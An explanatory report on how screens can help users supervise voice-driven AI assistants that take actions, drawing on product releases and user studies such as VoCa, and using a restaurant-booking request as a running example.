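# Visual interfaces for voice-driven AI assistants

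## Voice assistants that act, and what it takes to supervise one

A voice-driven assistant is an AI system that takes spoken requests and can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Earlier assistants needed little supervision because mishearing a request led to minor mistakes, such as playing the wrong song. Amazon introduced Alexa in 2014 with the idea that people would talk to machines the way they talk to each other, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Unveils Line of Tablets Powered by Alexa+* (2026). Mint's *Amazon Alexa+ review* reports that most owners ended up using it for timers, reminders, music and the occasional weather forecast.

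The stakes rose when companies connected speech to agents, AI systems that take a series of actions with tools or software to reach a goal. Much of this happened in the second half of 2026. In July, Anthropic let the voice mode of its assistant Claude use connected services such as Notion and Canva, as Gangwar reported in *Claude's voice mode is getting a lot more useful* (2026). In August, Google let its spoken assistant, Gemini Live, pass tasks to Spark, an agent that can keep working for days across documents, spreadsheets and the web with the app closed, according to The Next Web's *Gemini Live gains agentic tasks, voice inbox control and personal intelligence* (2026). Since September 23, ChatGPT users have been able to ask aloud for a spreadsheet, work in a browser, or an action in a connected app, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

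OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) reports that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT, though that figure includes dictation, where speech only replaces typing. Google says 63% of Gemini users speak to it.

Somebody has to supervise an assistant that acts, which means noticing what it does, judging whether it is right, and correcting it in time. The basic reason for adding a screen is that information on it stays visible, while speech is gone once the user has heard it.

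### A request with gaps in it

Suppose a user says, "Book a table for four near the station on Friday at seven, and tell Ana." Products already offer to do this sort of errand. In Italy, customers of Alexa+, which Amazon rebuilt on generative AI, can ask for a restaurant that suits the occasion, check for a free table and book it through the reservation service TheFork, according to Sky TG24's *Prenotare un ristorante parlando con Alexa, da oggi si può* (2026). Alexa+ also connects to OpenTable, but Engadget's *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* reports that early adopters complain of having to double-check its work.

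The request is ambiguous in several ways, although it sounds complete. A city may have several stations. "Friday", said on a Friday morning, could mean today or a week from today. The user's contacts may include two Anas. It is also unclear whether Ana is one of the four, and whether to tell her that she is invited, that the others expect her, or only that the user will be out. Presumably the message should wait until the restaurant has confirmed, but the user didn't say so.

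A friend would resolve most of this from memory, but an assistant relies on things like a contact list, a location and a clock, and even the clock can mislead. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice*, ChatGPT interprets "today" and "tomorrow" by the time zone of the device or browser, and users whose answers seem off should check that setting or give the exact date, time zone or location. The user can usually cancel a table booked near the wrong station, but can't take back an invitation that the wrong Ana has read. A screen could show all three parts of the job before they take effect, as a pin on a map, a booking form and a draft message.

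### Three ways to build the voice

How a voice system works partly determines what a screen can usefully show. OpenAI has shipped three designs, most recently GPT-Live in July 2026.

The oldest design is a cascade. A speech-to-text model transcribes what the user said, a large language model writes a reply, and a text-to-speech model reads it aloud. Each model waits for the one before it, so answers come slowly. The transcript also drops tone and pacing, as the OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani point out in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (2026).

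A turn-based audio model, such as the one behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, replaces the chain with one model that takes in and produces sound. It answers faster, but it still needs a small separate model, the turn detector, which uses silence to detect when the user has finished. The detector can end the turn too late, which slows the conversation, or too early, which cuts the user off. For example, someone who pauses after "near the" to remember the name of the station may get a reply to half a request.

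GPT-Live is full-duplex, meaning that it processes incoming sound continuously, even while it is speaking. Many times a second, it chooses whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. The audio path has no turn detector, and the user can say "actually, make it five" while the assistant is still talking. In an early evaluation, the language-tutoring company Speak found almost 80% fewer interruptions of its learners than with earlier turn-based systems, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). In late October 2026, ChatGPT's settings still listed all three designs, under the names Live, Advanced and Standard.

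Whether the text on the screen shows what the assistant is acting on depends on the design. In a cascade, the language model works from the transcript, so a wrong word on the screen is also wrong in the request. An audio model works from sound, and the text is a by-product. GPT-Live's server assembles this text from partial transcripts and timing signals. Uberti and Malkani explain that the newest message's wording, timing and even the speaker it is attributed to can change as more speech arrives. OpenAI warns users that voice transcripts are not verbatim records. With an audio model, the transcript could therefore show the right station while the assistant acts on the wrong one, or the reverse.

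OpenAI had people hold matched conversations of five to ten minutes with GPT-Live and with Advanced Voice Mode. Participants strongly preferred GPT-Live on measures such as turn-taking, interruptions, flow and naturalness. These measures reflect how pleasant a conversation is and don't show whether the same people would notice a mistake, such as a booking for the wrong Friday.

### Delegation

A model that has to answer within a fraction of a second has little time to reason. The previous ChatGPT voice mode ran on a model from the GPT-4o era, as Willison noted in *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), so people who spoke to ChatGPT got an older model than people who typed. OpenAI addresses this by having the conversational model delegate tasks to a slower, more capable model that works in the background, which at launch was GPT-5.5. Outside developers, who got access in September, can pair the conversational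 model with GPT-6 Astra or with another company's model.

In rough outline, GPT-Live would pass the restaurant request to a background model, along with the context of the conversation. The background model would reason about it, search and use tools while GPT-Live kept talking. When a result arrived, GPT-Live would say it aloud. Because speech and delegated work run on separate paths, a slow booking site delays the booking but not the conversation. OpenAI leaves it to the application around both models, written by the product's developer, to check permissions, obtain any required confirmations and save the task's progress.

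The newsletter The Batch suggests that this separation might matter more in the long run than full-duplex speech, because the voice benefits from every improvement in the model behind it. But it also makes the assistant harder to supervise. The user hears the voice while a separate model does the work, so the voice can sound quick and confident even when the background model is entering the wrong date.

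The user hears a summary of the work, often a short one. OpenAI's sample code for connecting GPT-Live to Codex, its programming agent, instructs Codex to reply "in two short spoken sentences". That length suits listening, and the agent in this sample can only read files. But if an agent had compared nine restaurants, picked one and written to Ana, two sentences would leave out most of its choices.

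Talking over the assistant may silence its voice but not stop its background work. The application determines whether that work finishes or stops. The work can also outlast the conversation. Since July, users of the ChatGPT desktop app have been able to start several background tasks from one conversation, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Voice so you can have ongoing conversations* (2026). OpenAI's example was a user who asks ChatGPT to check a calendar for conflicts, search an inbox for flight changes and prepare meeting notes, and then goes to make coffee, leaving all three tasks unwatched.

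Google's newest system, Gemini 4 Live, behaves similarly from the outside. Released on December 2, 2026, it acknowledges a request at once and continues the conversation while it completes multi-step work. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* reports that it starts to speak after 0.39 seconds and scores 79.6% on Tau Voice v2, a benchmark for voice agents, up from 65.1% for its predecessor. Despite this large improvement, users still have failures to catch.

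### How screens joined voice

Systems that pair speech with a display are much older than these assistants. In 1980 Richard Bolt of MIT described "Put-That-There", a system in which a person sat facing a wall-sized screen, pointed at simple shapes and spoke commands to create or move them. Pointing settled what "that" and "there" meant. The user then saw the shape move and knew immediately whether the system had got it right.

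Amazon's first Echo speakers had no screen. The company added one with the Echo Show in 2017, and other makers released their own smart displays. On a current Echo Show, a spoken request to turn on a light also brings up controls for its color and brightness. Mint's reviewer found Alexa+ just as useful on speakers without a screen, except for tasks that need visual feedback, such as reviewing drafted emails. That exception matters for supervision because reviewing a draft lets the user check an action before it happens.

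ChatGPT's voice mode started as a separate screen with an animated orb. On November 25, 2025, OpenAI moved it into the ordinary chat window, where it shows a live transcript alongside images and maps. OpenAI's demonstration showed a map of popular bakeries and then photos of pastries at one of them, according to Engadget's *Now you can use ChatGPT Voice without leaving your chat*. Gemini Live at first captioned only its own replies. Google later added captions for the user's words, so people can check that the assistant heard them before it gets far into an answer, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini Live now captions you, Search Live gets homescreen shortcut*. GPT-Live added visual cards for weather, stocks and sports. Gemini 4 Live is now adding on-screen product comparisons, local results and step-by-step instructions to Search Live, Google's spoken search.

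Nearly all of these additions illustrate answers, such as a map of bakeries that helps someone choose one. Someone who has told an assistant to make a booking needs to see other things.

### Notice, judge, redirect, verify

Supervising an assistant takes four steps. The user has to *notice* what it is doing, such as entering the 18th as the date in a booking form. The user then has to *judge* whether that is right, which often takes knowledge nobody else has, such as which Ana is coming to dinner. If it is wrong, the user has to *redirect* the assistant, changing the date or the recipient while the change still makes a difference. Once the job is over, the user has to *verify* the result, preferably against something the assistant did not write, such as the restaurant's confirmation.

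A user who succeeds at one step of supervising an assistant can still fail at the next. They can watch a form fill up without noticing that the date is wrong, or notice that a message is addressed to the wrong Ana but find no way to change the recipient before it goes out. Even when everything goes well until the end, they can accept the assistant's announcement that a table is booked without checking.

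These steps help define transparency and control more precisely. Transparency is how well an assistant lets its user notice, judge and verify, and control is how well it lets the user redirect it in time. An assistant that logs every action but offers no way to intervene is transparent but uncontrollable. A stop button gives only nominal control if the assistant does not show what it is doing, because the user has no good basis for pressing it. By this definition, showing more on the screen does not in itself make an assistant more transparent. It makes the assistant less transparent if a wrong date becomes harder to find among forty lines of detail.

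### What a display reveals

Displays can then be sorted by what they reveal, and so by which steps they can support.

| Display | What it reveals | In the restaurant request | Steps it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Words | "Friday at seven" in writing | Noticing a misheard word |
| Result card | An answer | A map pin on the proposed restaurant | Judging the choice of place |
| Editable object | A pending action | The booking form, and the draft addressed to a particular Ana | Judging and redirecting |
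| Live view | The work | The restaurant's booking page as the agent fills it in | Noticing, redirecting if the user is quick, and verifying if the page confirms the booking |

Voice assistants mostly show pending actions on the screen as requests for approval. On the web and on phones, ChatGPT's voice mode asks the user to review these actions on the screen and doesn't accept a spoken yes. In Antigravity, Google's coding tool, developers can approve routine steps aloud but must click to approve high-impact actions. Both companies seem to regard speech as too imprecise for the most important decisions. When the only choices are to approve or decline, a user who would rather eat at half past seven has to decline the booking and ask again. With an editable preview, which shows a proposed action or result that the user can inspect and change before it takes effect, the same user could just correct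 the time.

A live view shows, in real time, the software an agent is operating. It matters most with computer-use agents, which click and type in ordinary software or web pages, because a wrong click may not show up in the final summary. Claude Duet, which Anthropic introduced in October 2026, is an always-on agent that takes text or speech. It asks before it sends messages, pays, signs or deletes, and a separate tab tracks its ongoing tasks, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App*. Only the user can mark a task as complete, which leaves room to verify the work. Duet displays a pending action and waits for consent, but it cannot yet show the user its browser, Inc. Russia reported. The same report relays Anthropic's caution that this early version handles personal errands, such as booking tickets, less well than business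 tasks, so seeing the browser would be useful for those errands.

An action trace, the on-screen record of an agent's plan, steps and stated reasons, can substitute for a live view of the browser and can be quicker to read. When GPT-6 Pro splits a task among several agents, the chat shows each agent's progress, and the user can open any finished part to check how the agent handled it, according to OpenAI's release notes. OpenAI's *Using voice* states that the desktop app keeps a task's progress and any finished files visible while the user keeps talking. However, a trace is the system's own account of its work, whereas a live view shows the booking page itself.

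Some screens show nothing about the task. In November 2026 Meta began to roll out a speaking avatar for its assistant, Muse, with expressions and gestures that match the tone of the conversation. It reacts while the user talks, which Meta says is "so you can tell it's following along". Google offers avatars to business customers, as Hale reported in *Google's creepy new Gemini Live Avatars want to try and make online* (2026). An attentive face, like GPT-Live's "mhmm", can reassure people that the assistant is still listening and they needn't repeat themselves. But when an assistant acts for them, users also need to see what it is doing. The avatar could nod when the user says "Friday" even if the assistant has entered the wrong Friday in the booking form. Muse users can choose voice only, the avatar beside the conversation, or a full-screen avatar, which takes up space that could have shown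 the form.

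## Deciding what the assistant says and what it shows

When an assistant has both a voice and a screen, its designers have to decide what it says aloud, what it displays and what it both says and displays. For the restaurant request, it could read out the places near the station, list them on the screen without speaking, or recommend one aloud while the list stays on the screen. The choice affects whether the user notices, for example, that one restaurant costs twice as much as the one next door.

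Much of the current discussion goes back to a short post by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI. In *On HTML as the current best default for LLM output*, Karpathy (2026) argued that people prefer to talk to an AI but to see its replies, because roughly a third of the brain processes vision. He expects replies to move from plain text to interactive web pages and eventually to generated video. *Building for Voice In, Visuals Out* (Pike, 2026) turned this into advice for developers. Pike's company, Forestwalk, builds an agent that listens in on calls and helps the people talking.

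The argument depends on four claims. People speak faster than they type and read faster than they listen. They can look over a display in any order and return to it later, whereas speech is gone once it is spoken. The evidence is better for some of these claims than for others.

### Speaking and typing

In *Comparing Speech and Keyboard Text Entry for Short Messages in Two Languages* (Ruan, Wobbrock and colleagues, 2017), 48 students entered short phrases on an iPhone by voice and by keyboard. The English speakers entered 153 words per minute by voice and 52 by typing. At those rates, the fifteen-word restaurant request takes about 6 seconds to say and 17 to type. The finished English text had slightly more errors when spoken (0.55%) than when typed (0.35%).

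These are best-case figures. The students sat in a quiet room and copied phrases from the screen, so they never had to think about what they wanted. Baidu supplied the speech recognizer, and two of the authors worked for Baidu at the time.

The students mostly preferred the keyboard for fixing recognition errors, and using it made them faster. Older systems often misheard spoken corrections too, so users had to correct those as well. The case for speech is therefore stronger for making a request than for correcting one. Karpathy says audio alone is not enough and that he wants to point at things on the screen. Pike expects people to keep clicking and dragging when they need precision.

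Speech suits requests that cut across an app's menus. Van Dam (2025), in *A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants*, gives the example of sending 40 euros each to two people, which takes one spoken sentence but two transfers in most banking apps. The restaurant request is similar because it combines a booking site and a messaging app. A screen, however, allows exact control and can prevent some errors, for instance by disabling times when the restaurant is full.

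A spoken request can also be harder for the model to handle. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) rewrote test questions to resemble either speech transcripts or typing with errors, and gave them to five small open models. Compared with the clean questions, the speech-like versions lowered accuracy by an average of 9.7% and the typing errors by 3.0%. Deleting hesitations such as "um" did not recover any of the lost accuracy. The largest drop, 24.1%, came from a rewrite that compressed the request.

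The gap between speech and typing appeared in arithmetic and programming, where the model had to construct an answer, but not on multiple-choice questions. A restaurant booking is easier than most of these problems, and the models behind current assistants are far stronger than the ones tested. An assistant that works directly from sound may not have the problem. But the result is a reason to be careful with dictation tools that tidy up people's words before passing them on. Shortening the restaurant request, for example, might drop "for four".

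### Reading and listening

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults typically read English non-fiction silently at about 238 words per minute. Its figure for reading aloud is 183. Silent reading is therefore about 30% faster, a much smaller advantage than Karpathy's description of vision as a "10-lane superhighway" suggests.

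How much faster reading is than listening depends on how fast the voice talks. Earlier studies cited in *A Lingering Question Addressed* found that people still understand speech well at up to 275 words per minute. The paper concludes that people's reading rate and their most efficient listening rate are very similar.

Suppose the assistant finds five restaurants and describes each in 25 words: "Trattoria Lucia is Italian, four minutes' walk from the station, about thirty euros a head, rated four point five, with a table free at seven." The five descriptions take 125 words. An on-screen table could give the same facts in six columns and about 41 words, including the headings.

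| How the user gets the five options | Words | Words per minute | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads them aloud | 125 | 183 | 41 seconds |
| The user reads the same sentences on the screen | 125 | 238 | 32 seconds |
| The assistant reads them aloud at high speed | 125 | 275 | 27 seconds |
| The user reads a table | 41 | 238 | 10 seconds |

These times are rough, because the reading rate comes from continuous prose and people read tables differently. But they show that most of the saving comes from using a table. Putting the same sentences on the screen saves about 10 seconds, and a fast voice would save more than that. The table saves another 21 seconds because its headings give once what the voice has to repeat for every restaurant.

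A user who only wants to know which places are free at seven can scan one column of the table in a couple of seconds, while a listener has to hear all five descriptions. An assistant that only shows the words it is speaking gets little of this benefit.

In a small experiment in *Chain-of-Talkers (CoTalk)* (2025), eight people answered questions about images using descriptions that they either read or heard. Reading was 15 seconds faster on average and 6.38% more accurate. Listeners replayed the recording 2.2 times on average to find details, and reading's advantage grew for busy scenes such as city streets. The researchers recommended that people read what they receive and speak what they produce, which is Karpathy's arrangement.

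Andrew Ng questions whether people prefer to read. In The Batch's *Building Voice-Enabled Apps is Easier Than You May Think*, he argues that most people find speaking and listening much easier than writing and reading, and that developers forget this because they are highly literate. Ng has a financial interest, since his fund backs a voice company, but his point about most people is reasonable. Someone who reads slowly may gain nothing from a screen full of text. Ng expects voice to complement screens, as the mouse complements the keyboard.

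### How long users will wait

Pike also favors visual replies because people tolerate more delay in them. Software designers have long aimed for responses within about 100 milliseconds, which feel instant, or within about a second, which let users keep their train of thought. Pike puts the limit for fluid speech, with interruptions in both directions, at about 200 milliseconds. Beyond that, people start to talk over each other and fall back on stiff turn-taking, as they do on a phone call with a lag. A map pin that appears late doesn't interrupt the user, so it can take the full second.

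The 200-millisecond figure is a developer's target, and Pike doesn't cite an experiment for it. Even Gemini 4 Live takes nearly twice that long to start speaking. Pike was writing before that system and GPT-Live came out. His complaint that voice assistants are "slow, dumb, or both" is less true now that they can delegate harder work, but delegation doesn't make the list of restaurants appear any sooner.

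A visual reply can also miss its one-second limit. If the software waits for a full second of silence to be sure that the user has finished, it has no time left to respond. Pike's team therefore sends the words to a fast model every one or two seconds while the person is still talking. In his talk *Voice In, Visuals Out* (2026), Pike describes a call in which he suggested filing a software bug that he and his co-founder were discussing. Within a second, the agent reported that it had filed the bug.

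A voice assistant can update the screen while the user is still talking, as long as it holds back any action the user couldn't reverse. Acting before the user finishes works well for filing a bug report, which anyone can delete. It is riskier for sending a message, because the user might say "on Friday at seven, no, make it Saturday". The assistant can still correct a pin on a map or a half-filled form at that point, but not a message that has been delivered.

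### What listeners miss

Several experiments show that people choose differently when they hear their options than when they read them. In *Splurging with Alexa*, Park, Han and Sela (2026) made the same offers by voice and in text. In one experiment, 218 students ordered an iPad and chose between 14-day shipping for $2.75 and 2-day shipping for $11.75. The faster shipping was chosen by 51.9% of students using a voicebot, 23.8% using a text chatbot with the same script, and 23.2% using a web page. Since the chatbot also held a conversation, the back-and-forth can't explain the difference.

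In another of their experiments, 234 students considered an upgrade to a luxury box of chocolates, then answered recognition questions about the prices and flavors. Those who had heard the offer did worse on the price questions than those who had read it, averaging 1.35 correct answers compared with 2.47, but both groups averaged 1.51 on the flavor questions.

The pattern also appears in purchase records. At a video rental service, 15,585 households paid 21.81% more per film in the six months after they started using a voicebot than in the six months before. Those records can't establish that the voice caused the increase.

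Park and colleagues then tested speaking and listening separately. People who heard the offer and answered with a keyboard or mouse still chose the upgrade more often, while people who read the offer and answered aloud did not. This is close to a direct test of Karpathy's arrangement and supports it, since the harm came from hearing the options rather than from answering aloud.

But hearing can't be the whole explanation. When research assistants read the voicebot's script to buyers over an audio call, 39.5% upgraded, compared with 62.9% of those who dealt with the voicebot. Park and colleagues suggest that people find voicebots rigid and brace for misunderstandings, which leaves them less attention for the price. If that is right, the problem may be smaller with today's more natural assistants than with the scripted ones in these experiments.

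Research by Kurt Munz and Vicki Morwitz, with more than 4,000 participants, included an experiment in which people reordering snack bars learned that their usual product was unavailable and were offered a clearly better one, with larger bars, better nutrition and higher ratings. *When a Voice Guides Our Choice*, by Munz, reports that listeners accepted the offer less often than readers. This is compatible with the iPad result, because in both cases listeners made less use of numbers that only mean something in comparison. Those numbers were a reason to refuse the iPad upgrade but a reason to accept the substitute snack bars.

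Munz also found that stating the difference partly solves the problem. Listeners did better when the offer specified how many more grams of protein the new bar had than the old one. An assistant could say that one restaurant costs "six euros more a head" than another, instead of reading out both prices and leaving the user to subtract.

Someone who has trouble comparing options may take the assistant's suggestion. Across the fifteen experiments in *Not-so Easy Listening*, people who shopped by voice chose the recommended item more often, but they also put off choosing more often. *Recommendation Modality Affects Choice* (Mariadassou, Bechler and Levav, 2019) found, in a sample of 724 people, that participants followed spoken recommendations more than handwritten ones, even though they perceived the speaker as less human.

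This is a concern for supervision because a user who only hears a restaurant recommendation may be more inclined to accept it, even if the restaurant is near the wrong station. But these experiments measured choice and memory and didn't include wrong recommendations, so they don't show how often listeners would catch such a mistake.

### Speech and screen together

An assistant with a screen can give people both speech and text. *Does textual feedback hinder spoken interaction in natural language?* (Le Bigot, Terrier and colleagues, 2010) reports one of the few experiments to include that option. In it, 48 adults looked for restaurants using a working dialogue system, which was available as speech alone, speech with a written history of the dialogue, or text alone. The written history made little difference to what people said, and the results suggest that it did little or no harm to the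 search.

The dual-channel theory of multimedia learning, from education research, holds that people process narration and pictures through separate channels, so a picture can support a spoken explanation. *Personalized Visual Support After Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026), a plan for a study, explains that under this theory, printed text should not duplicate the narration. On that view, an assistant describing a restaurant should show the map and not its own sentences. Le Bigot's result, however, suggests that showing text alongside the same speech does little harm, at least in short exchanges, and a transcript has other uses, such as catching a misheard "Friday".

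Pictures seem to make people happier with a voice system. In *GenComUI* (2025), twenty people gave a robot tasks by voice, once with diagrams that the system generated on a screen during the conversation and once with only a paper map. Nineteen preferred the diagrams. The median score on the System Usability Scale, a standard survey scored from 0 to 100, was 73.75 with the diagrams and 63.75 without them.

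The diagrams didn't save time, however. The median time was 6 minutes 47 seconds with them and 5 minutes 26 seconds without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants still rated the version with diagrams as more responsive, and some said they could see at once when the robot had misunderstood. But everyone completed the tasks correctly with both versions, so the experiment can't show whether diagrams prevent failures.

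The participants also disagreed about how to divide information between speech and the screen. Nine wanted more of it on the screen, five liked the balance as it was, and five thought speech should stay primary. Eighteen of the 20 considered visuals necessary for complex tasks, but some saw no need for them in simple ones. *Voice CMS* (2025), which compared voice with a graphical interface for entering data, similarly found that people liked voice for simple tasks but that the graphical interface did better as the tasks got harder.

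### How VoCa coordinates speech with a canvas

VoCa is a voice agent that talks while it writes and draws on a canvas, an on-screen area where notes, diagrams and tables stay visible during a conversation. Ge, He and colleagues (2026) modeled it on people talking at a whiteboard. Several members of the team had worked on GenComUI.

They started by observing twelve students work in pairs at a digital whiteboard for a total of 18 sessions. In every session, someone wrote or drew something while talking about it. In 17 sessions they pointed at material that was already there, and in 12 they went back to earlier content. The students didn't draw everything they said. One explained that speech and gestures were enough for simple ideas, but that describing a whole media-streaming process needed a drawing.

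A workshop with the students then helped the researchers map out the design choices. These include whether the agent changes the canvas before it speaks, after it speaks, or at the matching moment in the sentence. In the restaurant example, it could show the list and then discuss it, recommend a place and then show it on the map, or highlight each row as it mentions the restaurant.

VoCa mainly uses the synchronized option. When the user finishes speaking, a planning model receives the request, the conversation so far, a text description of the canvas, and anything the user has selected on it. The model then writes the speech and the canvas actions in a single script.

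The script opens with a *preface*, a short spoken response without any drawing, which can play while the model is still writing the rest. After that come *beats*, which are self-contained stretches of speech. Each beat is divided into *spans*, and a span can carry one or more canvas actions, which start when the voice reaches the beginning of the span. The software finds that moment from the speech synthesizer's timestamps for each word.

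VoCa cannot make a reservation or search the web, but an assistant that could might use the same format for the restaurant request. The preface would be "Let me line up the places near the station." In the first beat, a table of restaurants would appear as the voice said "Three of these can seat four at seven", and one row would light up as it said "Trattoria Lucia is the closest." In the next beat, the voice would mention that only outdoor tables are left, and a comment with the same information would appear beside the row.

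If the user interrupts, VoCa stops talking and cancels the remaining canvas actions. It keeps what it has already said and drawn, and its conversation history contains only the words it actually spoke. Otherwise, the assistant could proceed as if the user had heard about the outdoor tables when they had interrupted before it mentioned them.

VoCa can create three kinds of object on the canvas: written notes, diagrams, and frames such as tables or grids that fill up during the conversation. It can attach comments, status badges and highlights to them. It can also direct the user's attention by temporarily highlighting whatever it is talking about or by moving the view. This automatic movement pauses when the user scrolls or zooms, so that it doesn't interfere. While the user is speaking, a note on the canvas records the gist of what they have said so far.

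Two restrictions matter for what happened in the study. VoCa doesn't overwrite or delete its earlier work, so it revises by adding marks or new objects. Users can select and move objects but can't edit their contents, so they have to ask VoCa to change a word.

### Five days with VoCa

Eighteen students and recent graduates, aged 21 to 28, used VoCa in Chinese for five days, for whatever purposes they liked. They held 251 sessions with 1,307 spoken turns. About a third of the sessions involved learning something and about a third involved a decision or a plan. Others dealt with practical information, emotional support or games.

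The average System Usability Scale score was 76.9, which counts as good. The answers to more specific questions were mixed.

| Statement about VoCa | Participants who agreed, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| I understood how its speech related to changes on the canvas | 16 |
| The timing of the changes made them easy to relate to what I heard | 12 |
| Speech and canvas complemented each other | 11 |
| It usually adjusted as I intended when I guided or corrected it | 10 |
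| The canvas stayed clear in sessions with more content | 7 |
| I sometimes found it hard to keep up with both at once | 7 |

Nearly everyone understood how the speech and the canvas were connected, but well over a third sometimes couldn't keep up with the two together. Some participants didn't try to follow both at once. One put the phone aside during the reply and looked at the diagram afterwards, and sometimes skipped the speech altogether. Another cut off long-winded replies and read the canvas instead. For people who use the canvas as a summary in this way, its completeness probably matters more than exact synchronization with the speech.

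Some of what the agent said never appeared on the canvas, and two participants couldn't remember it or find it again. Others avoided this problem by asking for a written version. One participant, who was learning Dutch word order, had the agent write down its examples because hearing them wasn't enough to remember them.

What the agent said occasionally didn't match what it showed. In one session, it said it would highlight something in yellow, then highlighted it in blue. That was harmless, but if an assistant said "seven" while the booking form showed half past seven, the user wouldn't know which time it was going to book.

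Corrections worked less well than explanations. One participant, developing a swimming plan, asked for a column of tutorial links in an existing table, but the agent left the tutorials in a separate table with a note on how to combine the two. Two others said the canvas stopped changing after the first turn or two. VoCa's policy of adding instead of overwriting probably explains some of this. With a booking, it could leave an old form for Friday next to a new one for Saturday. But one participant liked seeing the crossed-out entries in a revised timetable, so a visible trace of a change can help.

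Twelve of the 18 participants wanted to edit the canvas directly, for example to separate overlapping text or delete something. Ge and colleagues caution that this wish might reflect a real need, but might also come from the prototype's restrictions or from habits formed with ordinary software.

A lasting record did help. One participant dictated a task list, came back about 35 hours later to report that two tasks were done, and saw the agent mark them as completed on the original list. In 37 sessions, people selected something on the canvas while asking about it, the kind of pointing Karpathy wanted.

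VoCa took a median of 4.42 seconds to begin speaking, about 22 times Pike's limit for fluid conversation, yet participants generally found the wait acceptable. Although real-time voice was the default, they used manual recording for 83.2% of turns, which let them control when each turn began and ended. One participant said the automatic mode didn't leave enough time to think. For tasks that require thought, a quick and fluid exchange may matter less than Pike's limits imply.

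The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the canvas was responsible for the usability score or that VoCa works better than voice alone. The researchers didn't measure where people looked, what they understood, or whether they caught the agent's mistakes. The agent could act only on its canvas, so the worst result of an error was a misleading diagram. People might watch more closely, or need more help, when an assistant can send messages and make bookings.

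### Working rules

These studies suggest how to divide information between voice and screen, but none tested a complete division. The examples here are for users who can look at the screen. A driver, or someone with the phone in a pocket, needs to hear more of the information.

| What the assistant has to convey | What to say | What to show |
|---|---|---|
| It has heard the request | "Looking for a table on Friday" | The request as the assistant understood it |
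| There are several options | How many there are, and one suggestion with a reason | A table with prices, walking times and free tables |
| One option costs more | The difference: "six euros more a head" | Both prices |
| It needs an answer before it can continue | "Which Ana do you mean?" | Both contacts, ready to tap |
| It is about to book or send something | The restaurant, day, time and recipient in one sentence | The booking form and the draft, open to changes |
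| It has finished | "You're booked for Friday at seven" | The restaurant's confirmation, left on the screen |

Speech suits short information that the user can act on immediately and then forget. Anything they may want to compare or come back to belongs on the screen, even if the assistant also mentions it. Prices in particular should be visible, because listeners remembered them poorly in the chocolate experiment.

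The assistant shouldn't read the screen aloud. It can suggest one restaurant from a table of results, highlight the row, then pause for a few seconds so the user can look at the others. Before an action takes effect, repeating some of what's on screen is worthwhile because the user may be looking elsewhere. Saying "Friday the 18th, message to Ana Ruiz" while highlighting the date and recipient gives the user two chances to spot a mistake.

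The spoken sentence and the form should use the same stored booking details. If the software generates them separately, they can contradict each other, as VoCa's yellow and blue highlights did. When the user changes Friday to Saturday, the assistant should change the date in the existing form, perhaps with the old date crossed out beside it, so the screen never shows two bookings when only one is going ahead.

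## Showing the user what the assistant understood

A misunderstanding is easiest to correct before the assistant has acted on it. If the screen shows the date as soon as the user stops speaking, the user can fix a wrong one in a few words. Once the assistant has booked the wrong day, the user has to cancel and perhaps apologize to anyone they invited.

People check each other's understanding all the time in conversation. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, called this grounding. The speaker and listener work together to establish that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand. Besides watching for signs of trouble, speakers look for positive evidence of understanding, such as a nod, an "uh huh", or a reply that makes sense only if the listener followed.

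Clark and Brennan separate hearing from understanding. In one of their examples, Groucho Marx says "I want you to meet Mr. Jones" and Chico asks where he should meet him. Chico misunderstood the sentence but heard every word, so a transcript of what he heard would contain no mistake.

The evidence people want depends on what they are talking about. For numbers and addresses, they repeat the exact words. Callers to British directory enquiries read the number back more than 70% of the time. In one recorded conversation, a person gave an address as forty-nine Skipton Place, heard "forty-one" back and corrected it at once. To check which person or object someone means, listeners tend to offer a different description ("Joe Wright you mean?") or point. An assistant with a screen can provide all three kinds of evidence.

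### Three ways to get the request wrong

An assistant can mishear the words, hear them correctly but misunderstand them, or connect them to the wrong person, place or thing. These errors show up in different displays.

Suppose a user asks for a booking on Friday at seven and the assistant hears "eleven". A live transcript exposes the mistake by showing "Friday at eleven". In the VoCa study by Ge and colleagues, the canvas noted the gist of what people were saying, and one participant wanted a way to correct misrecognized text. An audio model such as GPT-Live may act on something other than its transcript, so the user also needs to see the time that will go into the booking.

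An assistant can hear every word correctly and still misinterpret "Friday". A user speaking on Friday the 11th may mean the 18th, while the assistant assumes tonight. The transcript would show "Friday at seven", exactly as the user said it, so checking it would only reassure the user. The screen can expose this error by restating the request with its details filled in, such as "Tonight, December 11, 7:00 p.m., four people". A restatement that only repeats "Friday at seven" is as ambiguous as the original. Similarly, the screen could restate "tell Ana" as "Invite Ana to dinner" or "Let Ana know you'll be out", depending on how the assistant interpreted it.

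The third failure is misidentifying what the user's words refer to. Suppose a city has two stations, and the assistant picks North Station when the user meant Central. Restating the request as "near North Station" helps a user who knows the stations by name. A visitor may not know them, but can see from a pin on a map that the restaurant is across the river from the hotel. For Ana, the equivalent is a highlighted contact with a surname and a photo. If the user looks at a list of restaurants and says "that one", the assistant can highlight the row it has chosen.

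Assistants may often misread requests or pick the wrong referent even when speech recognition is perfect. In *Who's That Player?*, Lee, Lin and colleagues (2026) had five people watch soccer clips and ask questions aloud, and collected 215 utterances. Only 25 were unambiguous factual questions. Another 41 asked for opinions, rules or speculation, and the remaining 149 didn't specify which player, moment, statistic or part of the field the person meant. Lee and colleagues attribute the ambiguity mostly to these missing details rather than to recognition errors.

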